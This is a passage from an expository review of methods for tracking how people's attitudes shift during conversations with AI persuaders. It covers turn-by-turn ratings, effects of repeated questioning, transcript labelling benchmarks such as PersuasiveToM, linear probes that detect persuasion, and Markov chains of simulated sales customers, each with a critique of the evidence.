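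Longer conversations also show most of the movement near the beginning. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the share of people who changed the strength or direction of their position fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each turn, and from turn 21 onward most people no longer changed either. This count doesn't distinguish moves towards the other side from moves back, so it supports the early movement found in PersuasionTrace but can't confirm the partial return.

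### Appeals to logic, emotion and authority

With ratings for every turn, it is natural to ask which messages moved people. Moore and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, score each of the persuader's messages 0, 1 or 2 for three kinds of appeal that go back to Aristotle. Logos is the use of facts and reasoning, pathos is an appeal to emotion, and ethos is an attempt to establish the speaker's own credibility. They then averaged the scores over each conversation and fitted a regression, which estimates how each appeal relates to the outcome while holding the others constant. For person *i*:

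signed changeᵢ = β₀ + β₁ logicᵢ + β₂ emotionᵢ + β₃ authorityᵢ + β₄ first ratingᵢ + errorᵢ

Although the ratings were available turn by turn, this regression uses only one total change per person. In the standard group of 32 people, the coefficients were:

| Appeal | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.091 | 0.112 |
| Emotion | 0.008 | 0.877 |
| Authority | −0.097 | 0.048 |

If the changes are again on a scale from 0 to 1, users moved about 10 points less towards the persuader's side in conversations with one standard deviation more appeal to authority.

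The coefficients for authority and logic are almost equal, and their p-values fall just on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so they don't justify concluding that authority backfires and logic doesn't. With three independent tests, there is also a 14% chance that at least one will cross that threshold even if none of the appeals has an effect.

People's resistance could also have led to the appeals to authority, because the persuader chose its words in response to what people wrote. If it claimed personal experience mainly when someone was resisting, those conversations would show more appeals to authority and less attitude change even if the appeals did no harm. The scoring rules mostly excluded references to other people's expertise, so the result is about a persuader that claims expertise of its own. An AI that presents itself as someone with years of experience may well put people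 off in a way that citing a medical study would not.

A larger dataset of 750 debates, which Salvi and colleagues had collected earlier, provides some support. Appeals to authority also had a negative coefficient there (−0.161, p = 0.031). That analysis used a different kind of regression, so only the signs of the coefficients are comparable.

In the related-beliefs group, however, appeals to authority had no clear relationship with which cluster a person belonged to. One standard deviation more emotional appeal was associated with roughly double the odds of being in the cluster that moved a lot, and a higher first rating with nearly triple the odds. The appeal that seems to matter therefore depends on the group and the outcome. An experiment that randomly assigned which appeal the persuader used would give a much clearer answer.

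### How asking can change the answer

Asking people for their opinion six times in ten minutes may well change the opinion, or at least the answers they give. Moore and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, and warn that repeated questions "may encourage participants to stabilize responses".

There is experimental evidence for such an effect outside AI persuasion. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* (Yearsley and Pothos, 2016) shows that people who have to give judgements while evidence is still coming in can end up changing their beliefs less. If they were perfectly rational, their final beliefs would depend only on the evidence, not on whether anyone had asked for their opinion along the way.

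The proposed explanation uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model thinking. In physics, a system changes more slowly when it is constantly observed, which is called the quantum Zeno effect. The model predicts that people's opinions similarly change more slowly when they have to keep stating them. Readers can accept the finding without accepting this model, because there are more familiar explanations.

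One is the wish to look consistent. Nora has just told the researchers that her interest in the choir is 30 out of 100. She may feel that answering 60 a minute later would make her look easily led, and answer 40 instead. If she does report a jump, the same wish could also bring her later ratings back towards her first answer.

People may also use their last answer as an anchor and adjust it too little. Suppose that Nora's attitude follows the early-jump path, but that each time she moves her rating only halfway from her previous answer to her current attitude:

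| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 30 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Rating | 30 | 45 | 47.5 | 46 |

Her ratings now rise and level off, and the large drop after the second turn no longer appears. The total change is still about right, at 16 points instead of 15. Anchoring could therefore badly distort the turn-by-turn path while barely changing the before-and-after result. It would tend to hide an early jump, so it is unlikely to have created the one in PersuasionTrace.

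Hiding people's earlier answers from them might reduce how much those answers anchor later ones. Perini, Gronchi and colleagues report in *Quantum Zeno effect in decision-making* that coherence fell when people had a delay between judgements and no information about their previous responses. One would expect this if people rely partly on their earlier answers when they give new ones.

Rating the same statement after every message can also show participants that the researchers are looking for a change in attitude. Some people will oblige, and others will resist to show that they can't be pushed around. PersuasionTrace participants knew from the start that they would have a persuasive dialogue and report their beliefs repeatedly. It is less clear when they learned that their partner was an AI. According to the paper's appendix, they knew in advance, but according to its ethics statement, the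 researchers told them afterwards.

These influences push in different directions, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming, for example, that every trajectory is a little too flat. The control group in PersuasionTrace helps only in part. Its members rated their proposition as often as everyone else, which accounts for any drift caused by the questions alone. But the wish to look consistent matters most when somebody is arguing with you, and nobody was arguing with the control group about the proposition they rated.

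A better test would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

| | Ratings after every message | Ratings only before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | A | B |
| Neutral conversation | C | D |

If A, B, C and D are the groups' average signed changes, the persuasive effect is A − C when people give ratings throughout and B − D when they don't. If the first is 6 points and the second is 10, the repeated questions have reduced the persuasive effect by 4 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need nearly 800 people per group, or over 3,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

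As the anchoring example shows, though, the questions could change the path even if the endpoints are equal. To check, researchers could ask each person for only one rating during the conversation, at a randomly chosen turn. Averaging the ratings from each turn would trace the group's average path, and nobody would have an earlier mid-conversation rating to defend. If this path had the same early rise and partial return as the one from people who gave ratings at every turn, the shape would be much more credible. However, no individual would have a complete trajectory, so researchers couldn't sort people into clusters.

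### Dials during broadcasts

Researchers in political communication faced similar problems long before chatbots. In real-time response measurement, people turn a dial up or down as they react to a televised debate or speech, while a computer records the dial's position at short intervals. Some researchers add other signals. Fridkin and Gershon, for instance, studied viewers' facial expressions during the 2016 American presidential debates. Moore and colleagues describe their method as extending this tradition to conversations.

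Everyone watching a broadcast sees the same thing at the same time, so if 200 viewers turn down their rating dials within seconds of one sentence, that sentence is a likely cause. In a conversation with an AI, each person reads different messages. When 40 people give their second ratings, they have read 40 different second messages, so researchers can learn little about any particular argument from the average.

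The dial has weaknesses that a repeated question avoids. It usually records how favorably a viewer is responding to a speaker at that moment, and a viewer can enjoy a candidate's joke without agreeing more with the candidate's tax policy. PersuasionTrace measures agreement with one fixed proposition. A dial that doesn't move is also ambiguous, because the viewer may have a settled opinion or may have forgotten to turn it.

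### Ratings after the conversation is over

Another way to avoid interrupting people is to go back over the conversation with them afterwards. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, did this in an experiment with 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. An AI persuader, running on GPT-4.1, encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals over five turns. In three of the four groups, a second AI named Yuu took part as a fellow persuadee. The groups had 120 people each:

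- one talked with the persuader alone;
- one first had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu, who then raised doubts about the persuader's advice but accepted it in the third turn;
- one met the same Yuu without the friendly chat;
- one had the friendly chat, but this Yuu never accepted the advice.

After the conversation, participants saw every message again in order. For each of their own messages, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "You had accepted the persuasion at the time you made this utterance."

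These ratings can't have influenced the conversation, but they measure something different from the ones in PersuasionTrace. They record how persuaded people remember being, or how persuaded they think they were after reading the transcript. Because people already know how the conversation ended, they may remember a smoother shift towards that ending than really took place. They had also practised beforehand on ten sample exchanges, judging whether an AI had accepted the persuasion, and needed at least seven correct answers to continue. This could have taught them to look for a moment of acceptance.

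Recalled acceptance rose over the conversation in all four groups. It rose gradually when the persuader was alone. In both groups where Yuu gave in, it jumped between the second and third turns, when Yuu accepted the advice. It did not rise significantly between those turns when Yuu held out. The timing is strong evidence that people responded to Yuu, or at least that they later associated their own acceptance with Yuu's.

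The jump did not show that persuasion increased overall. Sasaki and Inaba also asked about eating habits before and after the conversation, on a five-point scale. Neither of the groups in which Yuu gave in differed significantly from the people who talked with the persuader alone. The group in which Yuu held out changed by 0.358 points less than the persuader-only group, a significant difference. It also changed by 0.625 points less than the group that chatted with Yuu and then saw Yuu give in.

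In the ratings for each message, people in the groups where Yuu later gave in recalled less acceptance during the first two turns, while Yuu was still raising doubts, than people who had only the persuader. Some of the increase in the third turn therefore reversed the earlier effect of Yuu's doubts. The experiment is better evidence that a sceptical companion weakens persuasion than that a persuaded one strengthens it.

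The measure of attitude change is also flawed, because the questions before and after the conversation were different. Before it, participants were asked "How often do you usually eat three meals a day?" Afterwards, they were asked how often they would like to. Someone who skips breakfast but has always wanted to eat it would appear to have changed without being persuaded. All four groups answered the same two questions, so the differences between groups are still informative, but the size of the change within any one group is not.

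## Labelling a user's desire from what they say

All the methods described so far require the user to answer questions, during the conversation or after it. Labelling requires only the transcript, so a researcher can label conversations that ended years ago, and a persuader can label a conversation while the user is still typing. But the labels are useful only if a reader can work out the user's attitude from what the user wrote.

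### Following a persuadee from refusal to acceptance

PersuasiveToM, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, tests whether language models can label a persuadee's desire from what they say. After each turn of a written dialogue, the model judges how likely the persuadee is to do what the persuader wants, choosing "likely" (1), "neutral" (0) or "not likely" (−1). Random guessing would get a third of the answers right.

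In one dialogue, Bob suggests a tour of a botanical garden to Alice, who would rather go shopping. The correct label after her first reply is "not likely" (−1). When Bob describes the rare plants, she finds them interesting but isn't sure they are worth giving up shopping for, which counts as neutral (0). He then praises the guides. She calls this intriguing but still wants to shop, so the label returns to "not likely" (−1). A model that always predicts a steady rise in desire would get the last label wrong.

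Models easily recognised what the persuader wanted, which never changes. GPT-4o was right 98.75% of the time about persuaders but only 50.10% of the time about persuadees. The best of the eight models, the much smaller InternLM-2.5-7B, reached 71.45% on persuadees, and the majority vote of three graduate students reached 84.62%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on persuadees to 68.72%, but the same instruction lowered the scores of five of the other seven models.

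The models made most of their mistakes about persuadees in the middle of the dialogues, since an opening refusal and a closing agreement are easy to recognise. This is a serious weakness for anyone tracking how a persuadee's desire changes during a dialogue, because the middle turns are what such tracking adds to a before-and-after comparison.

Yu and colleagues also counted the dialogues in which a model answered every question about the persuadee's desire correctly. The best model did so in 24.70% of dialogues, and the students did so in 61.11%. They conclude that models can't follow changing mental states through a whole dialogue. But the best model's low figure adds little to what its overall accuracy of 71.45% already showed. Each dialogue has about 4.7 such questions, so a model with that accuracy, making mistakes at random, would answer all of them correctly in about 21% of dialogues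 (0.7145 to the power of 4.7).

Models can do well on similar questions about real people. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested them on counselling sessions, emotional support chats and the charity conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected. Most models picked the right description of a speaker's mental state at least 80% of the time. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on PersuasiveToM, because DialToM used different questions and kept only those whose answers human checkers had found clear.

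The models then had to choose which of four continuations fitted a description of the speaker's mental state, without seeing the dialogue. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83%. The task is artificial without the dialogue, but a human expert answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly. A model can apparently describe a person's state correctly but fail to predict from that description what the person will say next, which is what a persuader would want the label for.

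### Who wrote the dialogues

Alice and Bob are fictional characters in dialogues that GPT-4 generated, including the persuadees' replies. Yu and colleagues took 525 of these dialogues from an earlier collection called DailyPersuasion, 15 from each of its 35 domains. They describe the persuadee as starting out wanting something different from what the persuader wants, and ending up agreeing to the proposal or considering it.

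Three graduate students labelled 25 dialogues, and the researchers used these to write instructions for another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which labelled the rest. On a sample of 100 dialogues, agreement between annotators on the persuadee's desire was 0.76 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the labels are fairly consistent, but not that they match what persuadees really wanted, because no real people were being persuaded in these dialogues.

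The dialogues also differ from real persuasion. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind*, describe a persuadee who is supposed to favour investing in a shopping mall but brings up city growth, one of the persuader's arguments for investing in housing. He also asks about the long run just before the persuader uses a strategy called "long-term investment". Zhang and Zhou attribute such exchanges to the two roles sharing information that real people would keep from each other. A persuadee who asks for the argument that comes next will look easy to persuade.

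They then had GPT-3.5 judge whether the persuadees in two collections of dialogues had been persuaded. In the simple test, the model read a dialogue from the persuadee's point of view and labelled the persuadee as persuaded or not. In the stricter test, it inferred the persuadee's beliefs and desires and then checked whether the persuader had addressed them.

| Dialogues | Persuaded, simple test | Persuaded, stricter test |
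|---|---|---|
| DailyPersuasion, written by GPT-4 | 90.75% | 54.80% |
| Charity conversations between people | 88.87% | 79.87% |

The 54.80% figure shouldn't be taken as the true success rate, because Zhang and Zhou designed the stricter test alongside their own dialogue collection, which they built on the same theory and which scored well on the test. But changing the question cut the apparent success rate of the same dialogues by 36 percentage points. The simple test also seems to greatly overstate the success of the human conversations, since more than a third of the people who agreed to donate in them gave nothing.

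### From sentences to labels

Ma and colleagues relabelled the PersuasiveToM dialogues using more explicit rules. For the persuadee's first message, annotators work as follows:

1. Mark each sentence that expresses appreciation of the target as positive, for example "This sounds interesting."
2. Mark each sentence that expresses a concern or uncertainty, or supports something contrary to the target, as negative. "I am not sure" counts as negative.
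3. Ignore neutral sentences.
4. Label the message 1 if it has only positive sentences, −1 if it has only negative ones, and 0 if it has both.

From the second message on, annotators also consider the persuadee's earlier objections. They drop any that the dialogue has since addressed or mitigated, and treat the rest as if the persuadee had just repeated them.

Suppose the library's assistant suggests the choir to another user, Leo, who replies that he never gets home from work before eight. The assistant writes that nobody needs to read music, and Leo says that's a relief. The assistant mentions the two concerts a year, and Leo says those sound fun. It finally explains that rehearsals start at half past eight, and Leo says that would suit him.

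| Turn | New in Leo's reply | Objection carried over | Label with the rule | Label without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative: gets home late | None | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Positive: relieved about the music | Gets home late | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Positive: likes the concerts | Gets home late | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Positive: the time suits him | None | 1 | 1 |

Without the rule, Leo's label jumps from unwilling to willing after one message and stays there. With it, his label rises in two steps, the second when the assistant answers his objection. His average label falls from 0.5 to 0, although his messages are the same. The rule can also change the final label in a conversation. The assistant never addressed Nora's objection that her Thursdays were full, so if "Maybe you're right" counts as positive, her last message gets a 1 without the rule and a 0 with it.

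Carrying objections over is sensible, because people don't usually repeat a problem in every message. But the scheme doesn't carry praise over. If Leo had answered the third message by asking what membership costs, which is neither positive nor negative, his label would have dropped from 0 to −1, because only his old objection would still have counted.

It is also unclear whether a reply from the persuader is enough to settle an objection or whether the user has to accept it. If a reply is enough, the persuader can raise the label by answering, even if the answer doesn't satisfy the user. This seems to happen in one published case. A man called Tom is invited to a neighbourhood cleanup and says twice that he is reluctant to give up his time. The persuader assures him that the event takes only a few hours and is rewarding. Tom ends by saying that it sounds like a good cause and that meeting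 the neighbours might be nice, but he never takes back his objection or says that he'll come. The annotators labelled him 1, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the small open model Qwen3-8B all labelled him 0. GPT-5's explanation was that Tom still didn't want to spend his free time on the cleanup.

The rules give Alice a different trajectory from the one in PersuasiveToM. Her third reply contains both praise and an objection, so it should get a 0, but PersuasiveToM labels it −1. Under the rules she is still wavering at that point, whereas PersuasiveToM's labels show her refusing again after she wavers.

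A language model first labelled the dialogues, and volunteers then corrected its labels, flagged difficult passages and discussed them after each round. To take part, volunteers had to score above 90% on a test of 25 turns, and 8 of the 23 candidates failed. Ma and colleagues discarded passages on which the volunteers couldn't agree, and kept 504 of the 525 dialogues. They don't report how often the volunteers agreed before discussing a passage. Removing the most disputed passages makes the remaining text easier to label than ordinary conversation.

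The model that made the first pass didn't apply the carry-over rule to desire. It was told to judge desire from the current message alone, and its instructions mentioned unresolved objections only in the separate task of listing beliefs. The published desire labels therefore follow the rule only where a volunteer noticed the difference and corrected it.

### A negative average and a rising curve

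The resulting dataset, ToM-BPD, contains 3,926 utterances, an average of 7.79 per dialogue. Ma and colleagues count each utterance as one turn, so a typical dialogue has about four messages from each side. They interpret the average desire label of −0.17 as a sign that most dialogues begin with some resistance.

An average over all turns can't show that, because it mixes the beginning with the later turns. The average is −0.25 both for a persuadee labelled −1, −1, 0, 1, who ends by agreeing, and for one labelled 0, 0, 0, −1, who begins undecided and ends by refusing. The average also depends on how long people hold out, since a persuadee who refuses five times before agreeing contributes five labels of −1 and only one of 1.

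The last turn may be missing from the dialogues in ToM-BPD. Yu and colleagues count 4.9 turns per dialogue in the original collection, one more than in ToM-BPD. Ma and colleagues don't say whether the extra turn is the final one. If it is, the average leaves out the replies in which persuadees were most likely to give in.

Ma and colleagues give better evidence about the starting point in a separate curve, which plots average desire over the course of the dialogues. Desire starts low when the persuader introduces the target and gradually rises, so Ma and colleagues are probably right that persuadees tend to resist at first.

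GPT-4 wrote the persuadees' replies for stories in which the persuadee is eventually persuaded, so the rise reflects the plot and is not evidence that persuasion works on real users. It is still a useful check on the labels, which would be worthless if they couldn't detect a change deliberately written into the dialogues.

Real conversations would have a similar problem if a dataset kept mainly the successful ones. Suppose 100 library users talk with the assistant. Thirty move up one step on the desire scale, 30 move down one step and 40 stay where they were, so the average change is 0. A dataset of only the 30 successes would show an average rise of one step, even though every conversation in it was real. A control group wouldn't fix this if the researchers selected the persuasive conversations by outcome but not the control conversations.

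The curve's gradual shape is also hard to interpret. As Leo's labels show, the carry-over rule can make a sudden change look gradual, and so can averaging over persuadees who give in at different points.

Ma and colleagues point out that the proportions of positive and negative beliefs closely follow the desire curve, and take this as support for modelling beliefs. But under their rules, the recorded beliefs describe the same positive and negative sentences that determine the desire label, so the two curves would move together even if beliefs had no influence on desire.

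### Inferring desire from similar cases

Ma and colleagues also built a system that infers the persuadee's desire while a dialogue is under way. It combines a language model's own judgment with labels from similar past cases:

1. The language model summarises the latest exchange in one or two sentences, including the persuadee's apparent response. This summary stands in for the intention in the first step of the belief-desire-intention procedure.
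2. The system compares the summary with those of 1,564 labelled cases from other dialogues and retrieves the five most similar.
3. It works out what share of those five cases has each label.
4. Separately, the language model reads the dialogue and assigns a probability to each of three answers: unwilling, uncertain and willing.
5. The system blends the two sets of numbers and chooses the label with the highest score.

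For each possible desire *d*, the score is:

score(*d*) = α × *P*ₘ(*d*) + (1 − α) × *P*ᵣ(*d*)

*P*ₘ is the model's probability, *P*ᵣ is the share among the retrieved cases, and α sets the model's weight. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so both sources count equally.

One of the test dialogues concerns John, who has an interview for a job improving digital infrastructure in rural areas. His friend Mary urges him to study online privacy first. John thanks her but says he is "not sure how relevant" it is and he is mostly focused on infrastructure. The annotators gave him a −1, and four of the five retrieved cases were also labelled −1. Suppose the fifth was labelled 0 and the model assigned the invented probabilities below, which lean towards hesitation.

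| Desire | Model's probability | Share of retrieved cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, unwilling | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0, hesitant | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1, willing | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The model's ratings alone would give 0, but the blend gives −1. With these five cases, the blend would give 0 only if the model's rating for hesitation were more than 0.6 above its rating for unwillingness, for example 0.85 against 0.10.

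Ma and colleagues tested the system on 399 turns from 100 dialogues and compared its answers with the annotators' labels:

| System | Desire labels matched |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 50.43% |
| GPT-5 | 71.62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.26% |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieved cases | 72.82% |

The retrieved cases clearly helped Qwen3-8B, and two other small models gained at least as much. Searching with summaries also helped, since searching with the raw dialogue lowered the score to 64.67%. Qwen3-8B's lead over the large models is much less certain. It labelled only about five more turns correctly than GPT-5 and two more than Gemini, while the margin of error for a score of 72% on 399 turns is more than 4 points, or 16 turns, either way.

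The comparison also gave the small model, Qwen3-8B, an advantage that has little to do with understanding people. GPT-5 and Gemini had to choose between unwilling, uncertain and willing without seeing the annotation rules. Qwen3-8B had five cases, from dialogues in the same GPT-4 collection, that the same annotators had labelled by those rules. Some of its improvement may come from learning how these annotators use the labels. Giving GPT-5 the written rules or a few labelled examples would show how much.

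### When readers disagree about a label

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-8B without retrieval all gave John a 0. He said he wasn't sure, which in ordinary English means he was uncertain, and "uncertain" was one of the options. Under the annotation rules, the same words count as negative. The label is −1, presumably because John's thanks are treated as politeness towards Mary and he says nothing else positive about studying privacy. Both readings are reasonable, but they differ over what the middle of the scale means.

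Ma and colleagues count the three answers of 0 as failures to capture John's state of mind. But John exists only in a few sentences written by GPT-4, so no further fact about him could settle whether those answers are wrong. An accuracy of 72% on this dataset therefore means that a system's answers match one labelling convention 72% of the time.

The labelling convention affects how much persuasion a study finds. Suppose that John later agrees without reservation, which any reader would label 1. He has then moved two steps by the annotators' labels but only one by GPT-5's. The annotators also chose the label further from 0 for Tom, but at the end of the dialogue. In both cases, their labels give a steeper rise than the models' labels. Ma and colleagues picked these two cases to illustrate their system, so they don't prove a general bias, but anyone comparing curves from different studies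 should check how each study labels polite doubt.

Random mistakes do less harm to an average, since many cancel out, but they can make individual trajectories unreliable. If a system gets each label right 72.82% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get both the first and the last label right in only 53% of dialogues.

Checking whether a label matches what a person thinks requires the person's own report. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used online discussions in which the person who posted an opinion confirmed whether a reply had changed it. Language models' judgments agreed only slightly with these reports, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178. If half the people had changed their minds and a model answered yes half the time, the higher figure would mean agreement in about 59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

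This task was presumably harder than labelling John, because a model that could read the person's confirmation would hardly have needed to judge anything. The result suggests that models are poor at telling which arguments change minds, so a model's opinion that a message was persuasive can't replace asking the person who read it. The result is little evidence of how well models recognise open agreement in a transcript.

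### The test with volunteers

Ma and colleagues also had six volunteers talk to their system. Each volunteer chose five topics, such as buying a product or taking part in a community activity, and played the persuadee. The volunteers talked with Ma and colleagues' persuader, which ran on Qwen3-8B and used the inferred desires and beliefs, and with two versions of GPT-5, one of which planned its messages step by step. Five graduate students with a background in linguistics then compared the systems turn by turn.

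The judges found the Qwen3-8B system more persuasive than plain GPT-5 in 42.78% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.31%, with the rest tied. Against the GPT-5 version that planned its messages, the figures were 42.51% and 36.29%, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The Qwen3-8B system's clearest advantage was in identifying what was on the persuadee's mind, where it beat plain GPT-5 by 55.23% to 26.47%.

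Some of this advantage may come from the instructions. The Qwen3-8B system was told to continue in a "natural and supportive way", while plain GPT-5 was told to be concise and straightforward. The three persuaders therefore differed in tone as well as in what they inferred about the volunteer.

More importantly, the test did not measure whether the volunteers' attitudes changed. Ma and colleagues report no ratings from the volunteers before or after a conversation, and the win rates are based on other people's opinions of the persuaders' messages. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the method makes persuasive systems more persuasive.

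The paper prints all three conversations for only one topic, in which the persuader tries to get a first-year student to join a gym. The volunteer raises the same worry about using the machines, in the same words, with all three systems, and later repeats the same doubts about keeping it up and fitting it into a timetable. This looks more like working through a prepared list of objections than reacting to each persuader. The conversation with the Qwen3-8B system, which the paper presents as the most successful, ends with the volunteer agreeing to "think about it", while the system's record still lists doubts about the benefits, the commitment and the schedule. A private 0–100 rating at the start and end of each conversation would have shown whether the volunteer had become any keener on the gym.

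## Finding the turn at which a user shifts

Even when every message has a label, it can be unclear at which turn a user shifted, because the labels can go back and forth before they settle. In one DailyPersuasion dialogue, Sam's friend wants him to volunteer at a food bank, but Sam would rather play video games. GPT-4o labelled his six replies unpersuaded, uncertain, unpersuaded, uncertain, uncertain and persuaded. In the fifth he writes, "Maybe I can give it a try, but I'm not making any promises", and in the sixth he agrees to a couple of weekends. The turning point could be the sixth reply, where he commits, or the fifth, where he has clearly stopped refusing.

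### Asking a language model to name the turn

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, gave GPT-4.1 numbered transcripts and asked it for the number of the message that showed the persuadee being persuaded, or "None". In 56 dialogues from DailyPersuasion, it usually picked the last message. In 100 of the charity conversations between real people, its answers were spread more evenly across the middle of the conversation.

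One of the researchers checked about 25 answers from each collection and disagreed with none in the first and 4 of the 26 in the second. But accepting a proposed answer is easier than finding one. A reader who sees "message 12" beside Sam's dialogue will probably agree, and might have agreed with "message 10" too. Having two people choose the turn independently would be a stricter test.

The question also assumes a single turning point. If Nora's attitude had risen by five points each turn, no single message would account for the change, but the model would probably still name one.

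### A probability after every message

Jaipersaud and colleagues mainly used a different method, called a linear probe. As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists and returns the probability that the persuadee has been persuaded:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

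Each *h* is one of the activations, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant, but not the language model, until *p* is high for persuaded examples and low for unpersuaded ones.

The researchers trained the probe on activations from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They used about 100 synthetic dialogues per outcome, on subjects such as remote work and neighbourhood rules. Models from the GPT-4o family wrote the dialogues to scripts that fixed the outcome in advance. One persuadee, for example, was instructed to become more and more convinced but to withhold the decision until the fourth reply.

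The researchers followed each conversation by applying the probe to the first message, then to the first two, and so on. They scored the probe by the chance that it gives a higher probability of persuasion to a randomly chosen conversation in which the user was persuaded than to a randomly chosen one in which the user was not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

On 186 DailyPersuasion dialogues, the probe's score stayed low for most of the conversation and reached 1 at the second-to-last message. On 401 charity conversations, where success meant the persuadee decided to donate, the score was highest at messages 8, 10 and 12 out of a typical 20, and then fell. Asking Llama directly gave peaks at nearly the same points, so the pattern doesn't depend on using a probe.

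People in the charity conversations apparently made their intentions clear about halfway through, while GPT-4's characters did so only at the end. Synthetic dialogues are therefore a poor guide to when real people are persuaded. But these timings only show where the text best reveals the outcome, which may be later than the decision itself. Someone might decide at message 4 to give a dollar but mention it only when the persuader asks at message 9.

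Another weakness of the charity test is that too few conversations had failed, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more unsuccessful ones. If these differ in style from conversations between people, the probe could partly separate successful from unsuccessful conversations by style, without recognising persuasion. Style is visible from the start, so it wouldn't easily explain a peak in the middle, but it could raise the score throughout.

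The probe responds strongly to open refusals. In one failed conversation, its estimated probability of persuasion dropped sharply when the persuadee wrote "I just can't see doing that", then jumped during the friendly goodbyes. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal made the probe much more likely to classify it as persuasion. The probe detects stated desire, and politeness can cause it to make errors, as it can with human annotators.

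The shape of a probability curve can also be misleading. If *z* rises in equal steps from 0 to 2 to 4, *p* goes from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98, so the first step looks like a sudden conversion and the second like a plateau.

Probes take very little compute to run once the activations are available, so a company could apply one to every message its chatbot receives. Before relying on the probe to find turning points, the company would need to compare its results with users' own reports.

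### Chains of attitude states

A Markov chain summarises many conversations by counting how often users pass from one attitude to another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one in *MADS* to study sales dialogues generated at the Chinese company Baidu. The users are simulated, with one language model playing the customer and another playing the salesperson. A language model then assigns the customer one of 16 attitudes in every round.

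| Group | Attitudes |
|---|---|
| Negative | Refusal, resistance, disinterest, doubt |
| Neutral | Indifference, cautious, hesitant, weighing options |
| Positive | Interested, attention, consideration, seeking value |
| Acceptance | Active, cooperative, satisfied, acceptance |

The chain assumes that a user's next attitude depends only on the present one. If *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of times users went from attitude *i* to attitude *j*, the estimated probability of that step is:

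*T*ᵢⱼ = *N*ᵢⱼ / (all steps that start from *i*)

A smaller chain for the library's choir assistant could have three states. The counts below are invented, with the probabilities in brackets.

| From | To unwilling | To hesitant | To willing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | 30 (0.60) | 15 (0.30) | 5 (0.10) | 50 |
| Hesitant | 8 (0.20) | 20 (0.50) | 12 (0.30) | 40 |
| Willing | 1 (0.05) | 3 (0.15) | 16 (0.80) | 20 |

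If 100 new users all start out unwilling, the chain predicts 60 unwilling, 30 hesitant and 10 willing after one turn. After a second turn, the number of willing users is (60 × 0.10) + (30 × 0.30) + (10 × 0.80) = 23, and after a third it is 33.

The table shows how often users move from one attitude to another, but not when a particular user changed. Hesitant users, for example, become willing three times as often as unwilling users do. The table also uses the same probabilities at every turn, as if the assistant's tenth message worked as well as its first. That fits poorly with PersuasionTrace, where users' attitudes moved early in the conversation.

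Li and colleagues mainly use the chain to measure how varied their simulated customers are. For each attitude they calculate the entropy, which is higher when the next step is harder to predict:

*H*ᵢ = −Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ ln *T*ᵢⱼ

In the choir example, this gives 0.90 for unwilling users, 1.03 for hesitant ones and 0.61 for willing ones, with an average of 0.85. The maximum is 1.10 for three states and 2.77 for 16. Customers described only by demographic details scored 1.30. Adding a random zodiac sign raised the score to 1.76, and adding a Myers-Briggs personality type raised it to 1.81.

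A simulated customer who picked a new attitude at random each turn would get the highest possible entropy score, so a higher score doesn't mean a more realistic simulation. Labelling errors can also raise entropy. If a labeller using three states is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, a user whose attitude never changes will still seem to change in 18.5% of steps. The model labelling the MADS dialogues had to distinguish disinterest, which counts as negative, from indifference, which counts as neutral, so some of the recorded changes are probably labelling errors.

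The chain also pools users' replies regardless of what the persuader said, which can hide a large effect. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* counted what patients with schizophrenia said after each kind of remark from a therapist, over 66 sessions. When therapists asked about not taking medication, 58% of the patients' next statements leaned against taking it and 8% leaned towards it. After questions that invited both sides, 19% leaned against and 36% leaned towards.

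Baidu also used its simulated dialogues to train a voice system for real insurance sales. The conversion rate rose from 1.83% with the previous system to 2.24%, but the new system also handled speech differently, so the training data may not explain the whole increase. The average conversation lasted 1.54 turns before the change and 2.06 after it, so a chain built from longer simulated dialogues would mostly describe turns that these customers never reached.

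### When the chatbot changes its position

A persuader can also change its position during a conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* tracked both sides with 266 American participants and 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- reading a fixed statement against their own opinion, with the option of searching the web;
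- debating with GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side;
- debating with a version of GPT-4o that also knew their background, personality and written opinion.

Everyone spent at least ten minutes on the task, and people in the chatbot groups sent at least five messages. They rated their agreement before and after on a nine-point scale, which the researchers reduced to five points for the analysis. The chatbot started at one end of the scale and gave its own rating after the debate. The average changes were:

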